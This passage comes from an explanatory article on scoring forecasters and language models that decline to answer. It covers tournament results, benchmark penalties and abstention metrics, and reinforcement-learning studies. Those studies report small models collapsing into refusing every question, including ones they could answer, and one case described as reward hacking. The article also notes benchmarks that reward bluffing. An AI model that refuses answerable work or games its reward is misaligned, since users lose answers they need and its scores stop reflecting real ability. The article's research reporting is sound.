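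On the rare events alone, which had true probabilities of 5% or less, a constant forecast of 5% beat every model in both simulations. That comparison also favors the constant forecast, because whoever chose 5% knew the range of the answers and the models didn't. The models' FreeCiv forecasts were too high on the rare events and too low on the other 750. Even well-calibrated forecasts would show some of this pattern, just as the supermarket forecasts seemed too high for products with no sales.

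### Tournaments in which everyone gets the same questions

Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions, so it can compare them without adjusting for difficulty. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* cover 173 bots and 297 questions from early 2026, of which the professionals answered 99. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that bots couldn't copy them. It chose the ten best bots by their results on the questions only bots answered, then compared their median forecast with the professionals' on the other 99. Luck on the first set therefore gave bots no advantage on the second.

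The table shows the bot team's average score against the professionals. Zero means equal accuracy, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The latest result is from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
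| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bots had almost closed the gap by 2026, and neither of that year's differences was statistically significant. These results support ForecastBench's finding of parity without relying on forecasts from 2024. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten in the summer.

Some bots skipped questions even here, and the ranking depended on how Metaculus treated the skipped questions. Two bots in the spring had top-five averages but had answered only 51 and 137 of the 297 questions. They finished 41st and 21st because Metaculus ranks bots by the sum of their scores. In a separate ranking of bots and professionals on the 99 shared questions, a bot that had answered 71 came 15th by its total but would have been fifth by its average. These bots may have picked good questions, been lucky or had technical trouble.

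Summed scores can also favor bots over people who have less time to forecast. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that on August 20 a bot led the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to both, and AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company. Part of that success could come from answering and updating more often, which is useful to anyone who wants current forecasts but isn't the same as better judgment.

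Even when all forecasters answer the same questions, the choice of questions can favor some of them. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that AI now equals or beats top human forecasters on traditional questions, and that the next task is to learn how far this extends to other kinds, such as what would happen to the stock market if a particular party won an election. Results already vary among traditional questions. In spring 2026, the bot team beat the professionals by 3.5 points on questions with numerical answers but lost by 2.5 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.0 on multiple-choice ones. There were only 21 numerical and nine multiple-choice questions, so these differences may be luck. If they are real, the bots could have won a tournament where half the questions were numerical, instead of about a fifth.

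## How question-answering models are scored when they decline

Organizers of forecasting contests can fill in a skipped question with a forecast of 50% or the market price, but a question about an established fact, such as someone's date of birth, has no such substitute. A language model that doesn't know the date can guess or say "I don't know", and admitting ignorance is often more useful to the person asking. Evaluators have to decide how to score "I don't know", and two common choices reward opposite kinds of bad behavior.

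### Rewards for guessing and rewards for silence

Most tests of language models report plain accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right, so "I don't know" scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, compares models to students taking an exam with no penalty for mistakes. Because a guess has some chance of being right, declining never gives the best expected score. A random guess at a birthday, for example, is right about once in 365 tries. When Kalai's team asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

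The team also found that nine of the ten benchmarks it checked grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for declining. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates each reply from 1 to 10, and the rubric suggests that "I don't know" may score lower than a fair reply containing invented details. Four of the ten use language models as graders, and these occasionally accept a confident wrong answer, which slightly increases the reward for bluffing.

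Selective accuracy counts only the questions a model answered. This removes the reward for guessing, but it lets a model get a perfect score by answering only questions that are easy for it. Suppose three models take a test of 100 questions. The careful model and the guesser can answer the same 60 questions correctly and would have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The careful model declines those 40 questions, while the guesser attempts them all. A near-silent model answers only five very easy questions.

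| | Careful model | Guesser | Near-silent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 70 | 5 |
| Wrong | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Declined | 40 | 0 | 95 |
| Plain accuracy | 60% | 70% | 5% |
| Selective accuracy | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| Points if a wrong answer costs 3 | 60 | −20 | 5 |

Plain accuracy ranks the guesser first, although 30 of its answers are wrong. Selective accuracy can't distinguish the careful model from one that is almost useless. Deducting points for wrong answers puts the careful model well ahead of both.

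### How a penalty sets a confidence threshold

The size of the penalty determines how sure a model should be before it answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a number between 0 and 1. A model with a chance $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is positive when $p$ is above $t$ and negative when $p$ is below $t$, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$.

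For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which would give a threshold of two-thirds.) At 80% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should decline. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, and a threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of 9. A threshold of zero means no penalty, so the score is plain accuracy.

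Proper scoring rules reward honest forecasts but don't determine whether to answer. This rule also determines when to answer, because it assigns a score to declining. The threshold for answering stays the same throughout the test, whereas a forecaster protecting an average Brier score should skip more questions as the average improves.

The idea is much older than language models. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow studied machines that classify patterns and may reject a case instead of classifying it. Chow showed that the best policy is to reject every case in which the most likely class has a probability below a fixed threshold. If the loss from rejecting a case is a fraction $d$ of the loss from an error, the threshold is $1-d$. In the example with a 3-point penalty, a model that declines scores 1 point less than if it had answered correctly, and one that answers wrongly scores 4 points less.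 The loss from declining is therefore a quarter of the loss from an error, and Chow's rule gives the same threshold of 75%.

### Putting the threshold into ordinary tests

Before *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, researchers had penalized wrong answers mostly in special tests of hallucination (plausible but false statements). The paper argues that such tests can't outweigh the many popular benchmarks that reward guessing. It proposes adding penalties for wrong answers to those benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix software bugs.

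Under the proposal, each question's instructions would also state the threshold and the penalty. Some human exams have explained their penalties this way, including India's engineering entrance exam and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Stating the penalty lets a single model adjust how cautious it is, and that model may score highest at every threshold. Otherwise, a model has to guess how cautious to be, and one that suits a mild penalty will do badly under a severe one.

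Kalai's team calls this ability behavioral calibration. The model should answer exactly when its chance of being right is above the threshold, but it doesn't have to state a probability. Researchers can check this by asking the same questions with different thresholds and comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers.

Easy questions can hide bad decisions in that check too. Suppose the threshold is 75% and a model has a 95% chance of being right on half of its answers and a 60% chance on the rest. It gets 77.5% right overall, which is above the threshold, even though it should have declined the questions where it had a 60% chance. Researchers could find the problem by looking separately at questions that the model answers at a threshold of 50% but declines at 75%. It should get between 50% and 75% of those right.

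The paper acknowledges that its proposal treats every error as equally serious and doesn't account for replies that hedge, leave out a doubtful detail or ask what the user meant. Giving models a search engine doesn't remove the problem, since plain accuracy still rewards a guess whenever the search fails.

### Error against answer rate

Researchers can avoid choosing a single penalty by measuring how the error rate changes as a model answers more questions. They rank its answers by confidence, then calculate the share of wrong answers among the most confident 10%, the most confident 20% and so on. Plotting these error rates against the answer rate (the share of questions answered) gives a curve. The area under it is the average error rate across all answer rates, so a smaller area is better.

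Suppose two models each get three of five questions right. Ranked from most to least confident, the first model's answers are right, right, right, wrong, wrong, and the second model's are wrong, right, right, wrong, right.

| Questions answered | Error rate with the good ranking | Error rate with the poor ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 25% | 50% |
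| 5 | 40% | 40% |
| Average | 13% | 55% |

The models have the same plain accuracy, but a user can rely on only one model's confidence to decide which answers to trust. The area also depends on accuracy. A model that gets 90% of questions right and ranks its answers at random has an expected error rate of 10% however many questions it answers, so its area is smaller than that of the model with the good ranking. If two models' curves cross, the better choice depends on how many questions a user needs answered.

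Comparing models that answer different shares of questions can be misleading. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first has higher selective accuracy and gives wrong answers to only 0.05% of all questions, compared with 8% for the second. But it gets only about 5% of all questions right, compared with 72%. These figures don't show which model is better at deciding when to decline, because the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

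Zhang and colleagues explain that a single score can't establish whether a model declines at the right times, because every such score assigns a value to declining. Accuracy treats declining like a wrong answer, while the share of all questions answered wrongly treats it like a right one. Subtracting that share from accuracy puts declining midway between the two. A model that declines at random will therefore lower its share of wrong answers without making any good decisions about when to decline.

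At a fixed answer rate, a model can reduce its errors only by improving its answers or by choosing better which ones to withhold. If the answers themselves stay the same, the error rate is

$$\frac{e - (1-c)w}{c},$$

where $c$ is the answer rate, $e$ is the error rate when the model answers everything, and $w$ is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. Take a model that is wrong 40% of the time and answers 80% of questions. If all the withheld answers would have been wrong, its error rate falls to 25%. If it withholds answers at random, $w$ is also 40% and the error rate stays at 40%.

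To make such a comparison, researchers need a confidence estimate for at least one of the systems, so that they can raise or lower its answer rate to match the other's. They also need enough questions. At an answer rate of 5%, a 600-question test yields only 30 answers, so one mistake changes the error rate by more than 3 percentage points.

### AA-Omniscience

The company Artificial Analysis penalizes wrong answers in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). Models answer from memory, without searching the web. The instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but don't mention the size of the penalty.

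A second language model sorts the replies into four groups. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, whose answer is 24.8, it counts "24.8" as correct, "25" as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If the reply says that the model isn't certain of the value, it counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis reports plain accuracy and two other measures:

$$\text{net score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{correct} - \text{incorrect}}{\text{all questions}},$$

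$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partly correct} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The net score uses a penalty of 1 point, so the threshold is 50%. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partly correct answers and admissions of ignorance.

These measures give very different rankings. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. Since 21% of its replies were not correct, its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57% (between 51% and 63%, allowing for rounding in the published figures). LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had a hallucination rate of only 8%.

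*Introducing LFM3* (2026), by the small model's developer, Liquid AI, gives the model's other results on the test's public questions, with an accuracy of 7.07% and a net score of 0.50. The public questions are a good guide to the full test, since the models' net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | LFM3-1.7B, public questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79% | 7.1% |
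| Incorrect | 12% | 6.6% |
| Partly correct or not attempted | 9% | 86.4% |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 7.1% |
| Errors among correct and incorrect answers | 13% | 48% |
| Net score | 67 | 0.5 |

The hallucination rate is misleading here. Nearly half of the small model's answers are wrong, compared with about one in eight of Claude Fable 5.2's. Fable answers about 91% of the questions and the small model only 14%, but matching their answer rates would probably widen the gap, because Fable's error rate should fall further if it answers only the 14% of questions it is most confident about.

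A model's hallucination rate can even rise when it learns more. Suppose a model gets 50% of questions right, gets 10% wrong, and declines 40%. Its hallucination rate is its wrong answers divided by all the questions it didn't get right, which is 10/50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to three-quarters of the questions it used to decline, it gets 80% right and still gets 10% wrong, but its hallucination rate rises to 10/20, or 50%. Because the rate leaves out questions a model gets right, the more a model knows, the fewer and harder the questions that determine its rate. Two models' hallucination rates are therefore averages over different sets of questions, much like the Brier scores of two forecasters who chose their own questions.

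The net score resists this problem because its denominator includes every question. A model that declines everything gets zero, and a model gets a positive score only if it gives more correct answers than incorrect ones. On average, a model loses 0.4 points by declining a question it had a 70% chance of getting right, and gains 0.4 points by declining one it had a 30% chance of getting right.

The small model's tendency to decline is still useful. Qwen3.5-4B, a larger model in Liquid AI's comparison, answered 15.67% of the public questions correctly but had a net score of −57.17, which means it answered about 73% incorrectly. LFM3-1.7B had less knowledge but was much better at declining questions it couldn't answer. Its low hallucination rate isn't evidence of gaming, since a model with little knowledge should decline most of the questions, and Liquid AI published the accuracy and net score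 alongside the rate.

Larger models can also have low hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest, at 4%. Neither was in the top three for net score, so each scored at most 64. With a net score that low and so few wrong answers, neither can have answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for Fable.

### What the net score still depends on

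The net score discourages declining less when most models do badly. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, and a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth. In practice, every model answered at least 42% of the questions. The leader, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 had a higher accuracy, 39%, but its hallucination rate of 81% implies that it answered about half of the questions incorrectly.

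Scores have since risen a great deal. GPT-6 Astra led with 44 in September 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page. A model that declined every question would no longer look impressive on the net score, but the hallucination ranking still favored models with little factual knowledge. MiniCPM5-1B, another tiny model, ranked first with a hallucination rate of 1%.

The scores also depend on which questions the test includes. Artificial Analysis used GPT-5 to write and filter the original questions, and tried them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard. The negative scores in 2025 therefore show how models behaved on difficult questions, not how often they were wrong in ordinary use. In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores even though the models hadn't changed. Claude Fable 5.2's score of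 67 isn't directly comparable with the September results, although the harder questions make the improvement more impressive.

### SimpleQA's older measures

SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, let models decline but handled this less well. Jackson and colleagues note that it used selective accuracy and an F-score, which combines selective accuracy with plain accuracy. The F-score is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either is low. It equals

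$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{share of all questions answered correctly}}{1 + \text{answer rate}}.$$

A model that declines almost every question gets a low F-score because it answers few questions correctly. But the F-score encourages bad guesses, especially from weak models. Answering another question adds, on average, twice the chance of being right to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, so it raises the expected F-score whenever that chance is greater than half the current F-score. Given the AA-Omniscience results above, guessing would raise Claude Fable 5.2's expected score whenever it had more than a 41% chance of being right. For LFM3-1.7B, a 7% chance would be enough.

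SimpleQA's developers also suggested giving wrong answers a negative score but didn't specify the size of the penalty. The AA-Omniscience net score follows that suggestion and sets the penalty at 1 point.

### Whether one penalty suits every user

A penalty of 1 point suits someone who would accept any answer with a better than even chance of being right. A lawyer checking a citation may need to be much surer, while someone looking for ideas may accept less certainty. The next table applies other penalties to the same results. A model that declined every question would score zero in every row.

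| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold for answering | Claude Fable 5.2 | LFM3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 73 | 4 |
| 1 | 50% | 67 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 75% | 43 | −13 |
| 9 | 90% | −29 | −52 |

With a penalty of 9 points, a user would be better off with a model that never answered than with either of these two models. But that doesn't show how well they could do under that penalty, because they might have declined more questions if the instructions had told them about such a severe penalty.

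Jackson and colleagues consider their penalty harsh and suggest that a later version could deduct half a point for each wrong answer. A model that answered everything and got half of it right would then score 25 instead of zero. Under the present rule, it ties with a model that declines everything, although the two would be very different to use.

Models can tie at the top of the ranking too. A hypothetical, more cautious version of Claude Fable 5.2 could decline another tenth of the questions, on which the original gets half right and half wrong. It would get 74% right and 7% wrong, so its net score would still be 67, but its hallucination rate would be 27% instead of 57%. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, it would score 53 and the original 43. A lawyer should prefer the cautious version, while someone who can easily check the answers might prefer the original.

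Declining also burdens users, who must then find the answer elsewhere or do without it. Deducting points for declining has the same effect as reducing the penalty for wrong answers. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 and declining loses 0.2, a model should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 40%. This scoring rule ranks models in the same order as one that deducts nothing for declining and two-thirds of a point for a wrong answer. Not penalizing declining is therefore less of a restriction than it appears. The important choice is the threshold for answering, which should depend on the user.

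It also depends on how easily someone can detect a mistake. The announcement of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test (2025) says that models should never make up facts, but that unsuccessful attempts can be useful in other work, such as coding new features. This is in some tension with the proposal to add penalties to SWE-bench. If a programmer tests every proposed fix, a failed attempt wastes only some time and computing power, so a low threshold makes sense. If a faulty fix could reach customers unnoticed, the threshold should be much higher.

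Some systems can look up answers the model doesn't know, as long as the model recognizes when to do so. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with little knowledge but low hallucination rates may suit this role, because they can pass difficult questions to a search tool. The net score understates their value because it doesn't count answers found by searching after the model declines. But a low hallucination rate isn't enough, even in these systems. One built on LFM3-1.7B would look up most of the questions the model couldn't answer, but nearly half of the answers it gave from memory would be wrong unless it checked those too.

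A single net score also gives every question the same weight, whatever the subject or the harm a mistake would do. In the first results, Claude 4.1 Opus led overall and in law, but Grok 4 did best on health questions and GPT-5.1 on business. A hospital that picked the top model overall would not have got the best one on health, and an error about a drug dose would have lowered that model's score no more than an error about the history of a programming language.

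## What happens when models are trained to decline

Developers can penalize wrong answers during reinforcement learning as well as when scoring a finished model. In this kind of training, a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a higher reward. Ideally, the model would learn to decline only the questions it is likely to get wrong. In experiments with small models, training with this penalty has sometimes taught them to decline everything, including questions they could answer.

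### The reward and its intended effect

The usual reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-\lambda$ for a wrong answer. As with the test scores in the previous section, answering raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right exceeds a threshold, here $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

This reward can work well. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. With no penalty for wrong answers, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it got fewer than 2% wrong and declined about 10% of the easier puzzles and 60% of the harder ones.

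They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on difficult mathematics problems. Raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 0 to 10 points cut its wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but its right answers also fell, from about 89% to 63%, because it declined 34% of the problems. If a wrong answer really deserves a 10-point penalty, the change is worthwhile, since it raises the average score from −0.25 to 0.35.

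### How a model learns to decline everything

A common training method, GRPO, samples several responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Suppose a wrong answer scores −1 and a refusal scores 0, and a model responds to a hard question with six wrong answers and two refusals. The average reward is −0.75, so a refusal scores 0.75 above average and a wrong answer scores 0.25 below it. Training therefore makes the model more likely to decline.

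On an easier question, with five right answers, two wrong ones and one refusal, declining scores below average, so training discourages it. But a model doesn't learn about each question separately, so if hard questions dominate early in training, the model can become more likely to decline easy ones too. Once all the responses to a question are refusals, every reward is zero and the model has nothing to learn from, even if it could have answered correctly.

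Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this the "abstention trap" in *KARL*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on factual questions. Among the groups of responses that contained both refusals and answers, those with no right answers were the most common. With 64 questions in each training batch, the model soon declined every question. Larger batches reduced the early loss of accuracy.

Training often includes an anchor, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which might be expected to prevent this. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it can fail. Let $a$ be the model's chance of answering a question, $v$ the log-odds of answering, $v_0$ the log-odds in the original model, $q$ the chance that the answer is right, and $\beta$ the strength of the anchor. The push towards answering is

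$$a(1-a)\left[(1+\lambda)q - \lambda - \beta(v-v_0)\right].$$

The first part of the bracket, $(1+\lambda)q-\lambda$, is the expected reward for answering, and the last part is the anchor. Both are multiplied by $a(1-a)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time but only about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 tries. The anchor therefore has almost no effect when the model rarely answers, which is when the anchor is most needed.

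For the models they analyzed mathematically, Che and colleagues proved that collapse requires three conditions:

- Answering every question earns less on average than declining every question.
- The model decides whether to answer through a limited mechanism that all questions share.
- Declining is one of the actions the model can take during training.

A model's average reward can rise even as it learns to decline every question. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the rest. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −4.5, and declining scores 0. Answering everything averages −1.48, and declining everything averages 0. A developer who watches only the average reward will see an improvement when the model stops answering, although answering just the easier half would average 0.225.

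Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mix of trivia questions chosen to meet the first condition. On 500 questions that the model knew well, its median chance of answering fell from 100% to less than 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time.

In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model collapsed just as fast but began answering again after more than 6,000 steps. Mohamadi and colleagues saw a quicker recovery on their logic puzzles. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easier puzzles by step 80 but only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining everything. The recoveries suggest that a model can escape the trap if it still occasionally answers, although Gao and colleagues call the trap irreversible.

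### How large a reward or penalty causes collapse

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for declining while keeping the rewards for right and wrong answers at 1 and −1. They trained two small models, Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen-3-4B, on multiple-choice medical questions. The table also gives the chance of being right above which answering has a higher expected reward than declining.

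| Reward for declining | Answering pays above | Granite 2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Granite went from never declining to always declining. Training with the highest reward cut Qwen's wrong answers from 32.5% of the questions to 10.3%, but it also cut its right answers from 67.5% to 48%. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences could be luck.

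The results fit Che and colleagues' first condition. When it had to answer every question, Granite got 46.8% right. That is below the thresholds in the last two rows, where it declined most or all of the questions. Qwen got 67.5% right, which is above every threshold.

Declining every question also lowered Granite's score less than it might appear. The version in the third row, which still answered some questions, would have averaged about 0.32 under the highest reward for declining, compared with 0.30 for declining everything.

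In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent from Qwen2.5-7B that collapsed with a much smaller reward for refusing. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0 and a refusal 0.05, so the agent should have answered whenever its chance of being right exceeded 5%. It refused 99.9% of the time. When trained with no reward for refusing, it got 49% of the questions right. Models first fine-tuned on 5,000 examples of successful searches didn't collapse, even when refusals earned 0.8.

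Part of the explanation may be that standard GRPO divides reward differences within each group by their spread. In a group with only wrong answers and refusals, this reinforces refusing equally whether it earns 1 point more than a wrong answer or 0.05 more. Che and colleagues also showed that, once answers become rare, this division sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% whatever the intended penalty. That makes a model too cautious if the threshold should be 5%, and too willing to answer if it should be 82%.

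A model's accuracy can also change during training, and this can determine whether it collapses. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on school mathematics problems. The model was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so answering and declining would earn the same at a penalty of about 2.34 (roughly 0.70/0.30). The researchers then trained it with penalties above and below that level.

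| Penalty | Accuracy needed for answering to pay | Problems declined after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 37% | 1–3% |
| 1.9 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 | 90% | at least 99% |

At a penalty of 2.9, the model should at first have done better by declining everything, but its accuracy passed 75% within 40 steps and it kept answering. At 9.4, its accuracy reached only 77–80% before it stopped answering. By the end, it declined even the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Declining all of these was almost certainly too cautious, although eight successes don't prove that its chance of solving a given problem exceeded 90%, since a model with an 85% chance would succeed eight times in a row 27% of the time.

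### Over-caution without a plan

Training on hard questions can make a model decline easy ones it can answer, without any plan to hide its ability. Che and colleagues showed this by removing the reward signal from the hard questions and leaving everything else the same. The model then kept answering the easy ones.

Declining almost every question is also a poor way to earn the reward. Zhang and colleagues call their agent's behavior "reward hacking", meaning that it exploited a flaw in the reward. But the agent earned only about 0.05 per question by refusing nearly all of them, when it could have earned about 0.49 by learning to answer. By contrast, a forecaster who skips uncertain events to protect a good average benefits from doing so.

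These experiments weren't designed to detect deliberate strategy, so they can't rule it out in other models. The models that collapsed were also small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how easily larger ones would collapse. At least one frontier model hasn't collapsed, since Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 91% of the questions on AA-Omniscience.

### Ways to prevent collapse

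Gao and colleagues' solution, KARL, trains the model to answer before training it to decline. In the first stage, half the questions use a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups of responses with only wrong answers and refusals have no effect on training. For the other half, declining earns −1, the same as a wrong answer, if any response in the group is right, and 1 if none is. The second stage uses the same rewards as this second half for every question.

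The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of factual questions. The last two columns give the points per 100 questions with a penalty of 1 point and 3 points per wrong answer, respectively.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −17 | −127 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 13 | −75 |
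| Usual reward, penalty 1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23 | 0 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26 | −7 |

KARL produces more right answers than the usual reward, but also more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 1.5 points. One reason for the extra wrong answers may be that KARL counts a question as answerable after a single success. A model with a 10% chance of being right will succeed at least once in eight attempts 57% of the time, and KARL then discourages it from declining.

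Too much training without refusals causes the opposite problem. When Gao and colleagues used only the plain reward in the first stage, the model stopped declining altogether. The second stage then had no refusals to reward, so the model never learned to decline again.

Zhang and colleagues instead set the reward for declining separately for each question. They estimate in advance how often the model can answer the question, give a smaller reward for declining easier ones, and reduce the reward further if the model starts declining too often. With this reward, their agent trained from scratch got 46% of questions right, got about 30% wrong and declined 25%. Without any reward for declining, it got 49% right and 49% wrong.

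Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a mild penalty and increasing it once the model is accurate enough for answering to be worthwhile under the harsher one. They tested this only on a logic task in which the safe option was an unproved claim instead of "I don't know". The gradual increase prevented collapse there, but that isn't direct evidence that it would do so when models can decline to answer.

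Che and colleagues remove declining from training. The model must answer every question and give its confidence, and the developer applies a confidence threshold only when people use the model. The reward combines a Brier score for the confidence with points for a right answer. The Brier score alone would reward deliberately wrong answers to hard questions. If a model has a 30% chance of being right and reports 30% confidence, its expected Brier score is 0.21, whereas a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect 0. Che and colleagues proved that giving right answers enough weight removes this incentive.

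In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised accuracy from 43% to 69% and the share of questions answered after applying the threshold from 47% to about 80%. The researchers estimated confidence from the model's internal activity, so the results don't show whether its stated confidence would work as well.

### Whether models follow a stated penalty

Stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions is meant to let a single model adjust its caution. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, using penalties of up to 100 points. The models typically declined fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong loses 9.1 points per question on average, while a model that declines everything loses none.

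Training with the penalty in the prompt helped only a little. As the stated penalty rose from 0 to 10, the share of problems that the 4-billion-parameter model declined rose by 8 percentage points. That share varied by 34 points among copies that were each trained with one fixed penalty.

The wording of the instructions can also make models decline often. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the instructions set a 75% confidence threshold, the models declined an average of 20% of questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the share declined by only 0.8 percentage points. Eight other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, responded almost as weakly to the change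 in threshold.

Without the added line, a higher threshold made the 12 models slightly less likely to decline. One of them was inconsistent on 40% of the questions, declining at one threshold but answering at a higher one. Even when Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be right, the threshold barely affected their decisions.

Some evidence suggests that frontier models do better. Moon notes that in a case study by Kalai's team, four of them declined more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than they would have by declining every question.

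Moon also trained one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to follow thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a lower threshold that it hadn't seen in training. After training on four thresholds, the model mostly answered more questions at lower thresholds, as it should. But asking for a reply of only a few words made either version answer more than 90% of questions at a 75% threshold, so what it had learned depended heavily on the exact prompt.

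### Whether a separate filter works better

Developers can also leave the answering model unchanged and use a separate filter to decide which answers to show. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches using Qwen3-14B. Their simplest filter asked the original model whether its answer was correct and converted the response into a calibrated probability. They also trained a second copy of the model to recognize correct answers.

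On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the trained filter showed answers to 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. The simple filter showed answers to 20.2%, of which 23.0% were wrong. For every 1,000 questions, the trained filter showed about 264 right answers and the simple filter about 156, with roughly 45 wrong answers each.

Retraining the answering model with reinforcement learning produced no consistent gains. The filter had an advantage in this comparison, however, because it was trained on 2,000 questions and reinforcement learning used only 504. By contrast, Mohamadi and colleagues found that at high penalties, models trained for a particular penalty scored better than a model that stated its confidence and answered only when that confidence exceeded a threshold.

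A filter's threshold is easy to change, and raising it never lets more answers through. But the filter's probabilities may be wrong on new kinds of questions, just as students' calibration changed between German and US cities. Terven and colleagues' trained filter scored worse than declining everything when they used it on a different set of questions. Moon had the same problem after calibrating a filter on TriviaQA and using it on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. With a 75% threshold, the filter showed answers to 29% of the questions, but too few were right to make up for the mistakes.

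## How medical AI is judged on the patients it leaves unread

Medical AI systems also give no answer for some patients, often because a photograph is too blurred or dark to read. These patients still need a diagnosis, so someone has to repeat the test or send them elsewhere. Researchers often leave them out when calculating accuracy, which can make a system look more accurate than it would be for everyone who came to the clinic.

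### What happens when researchers drop unreadable images

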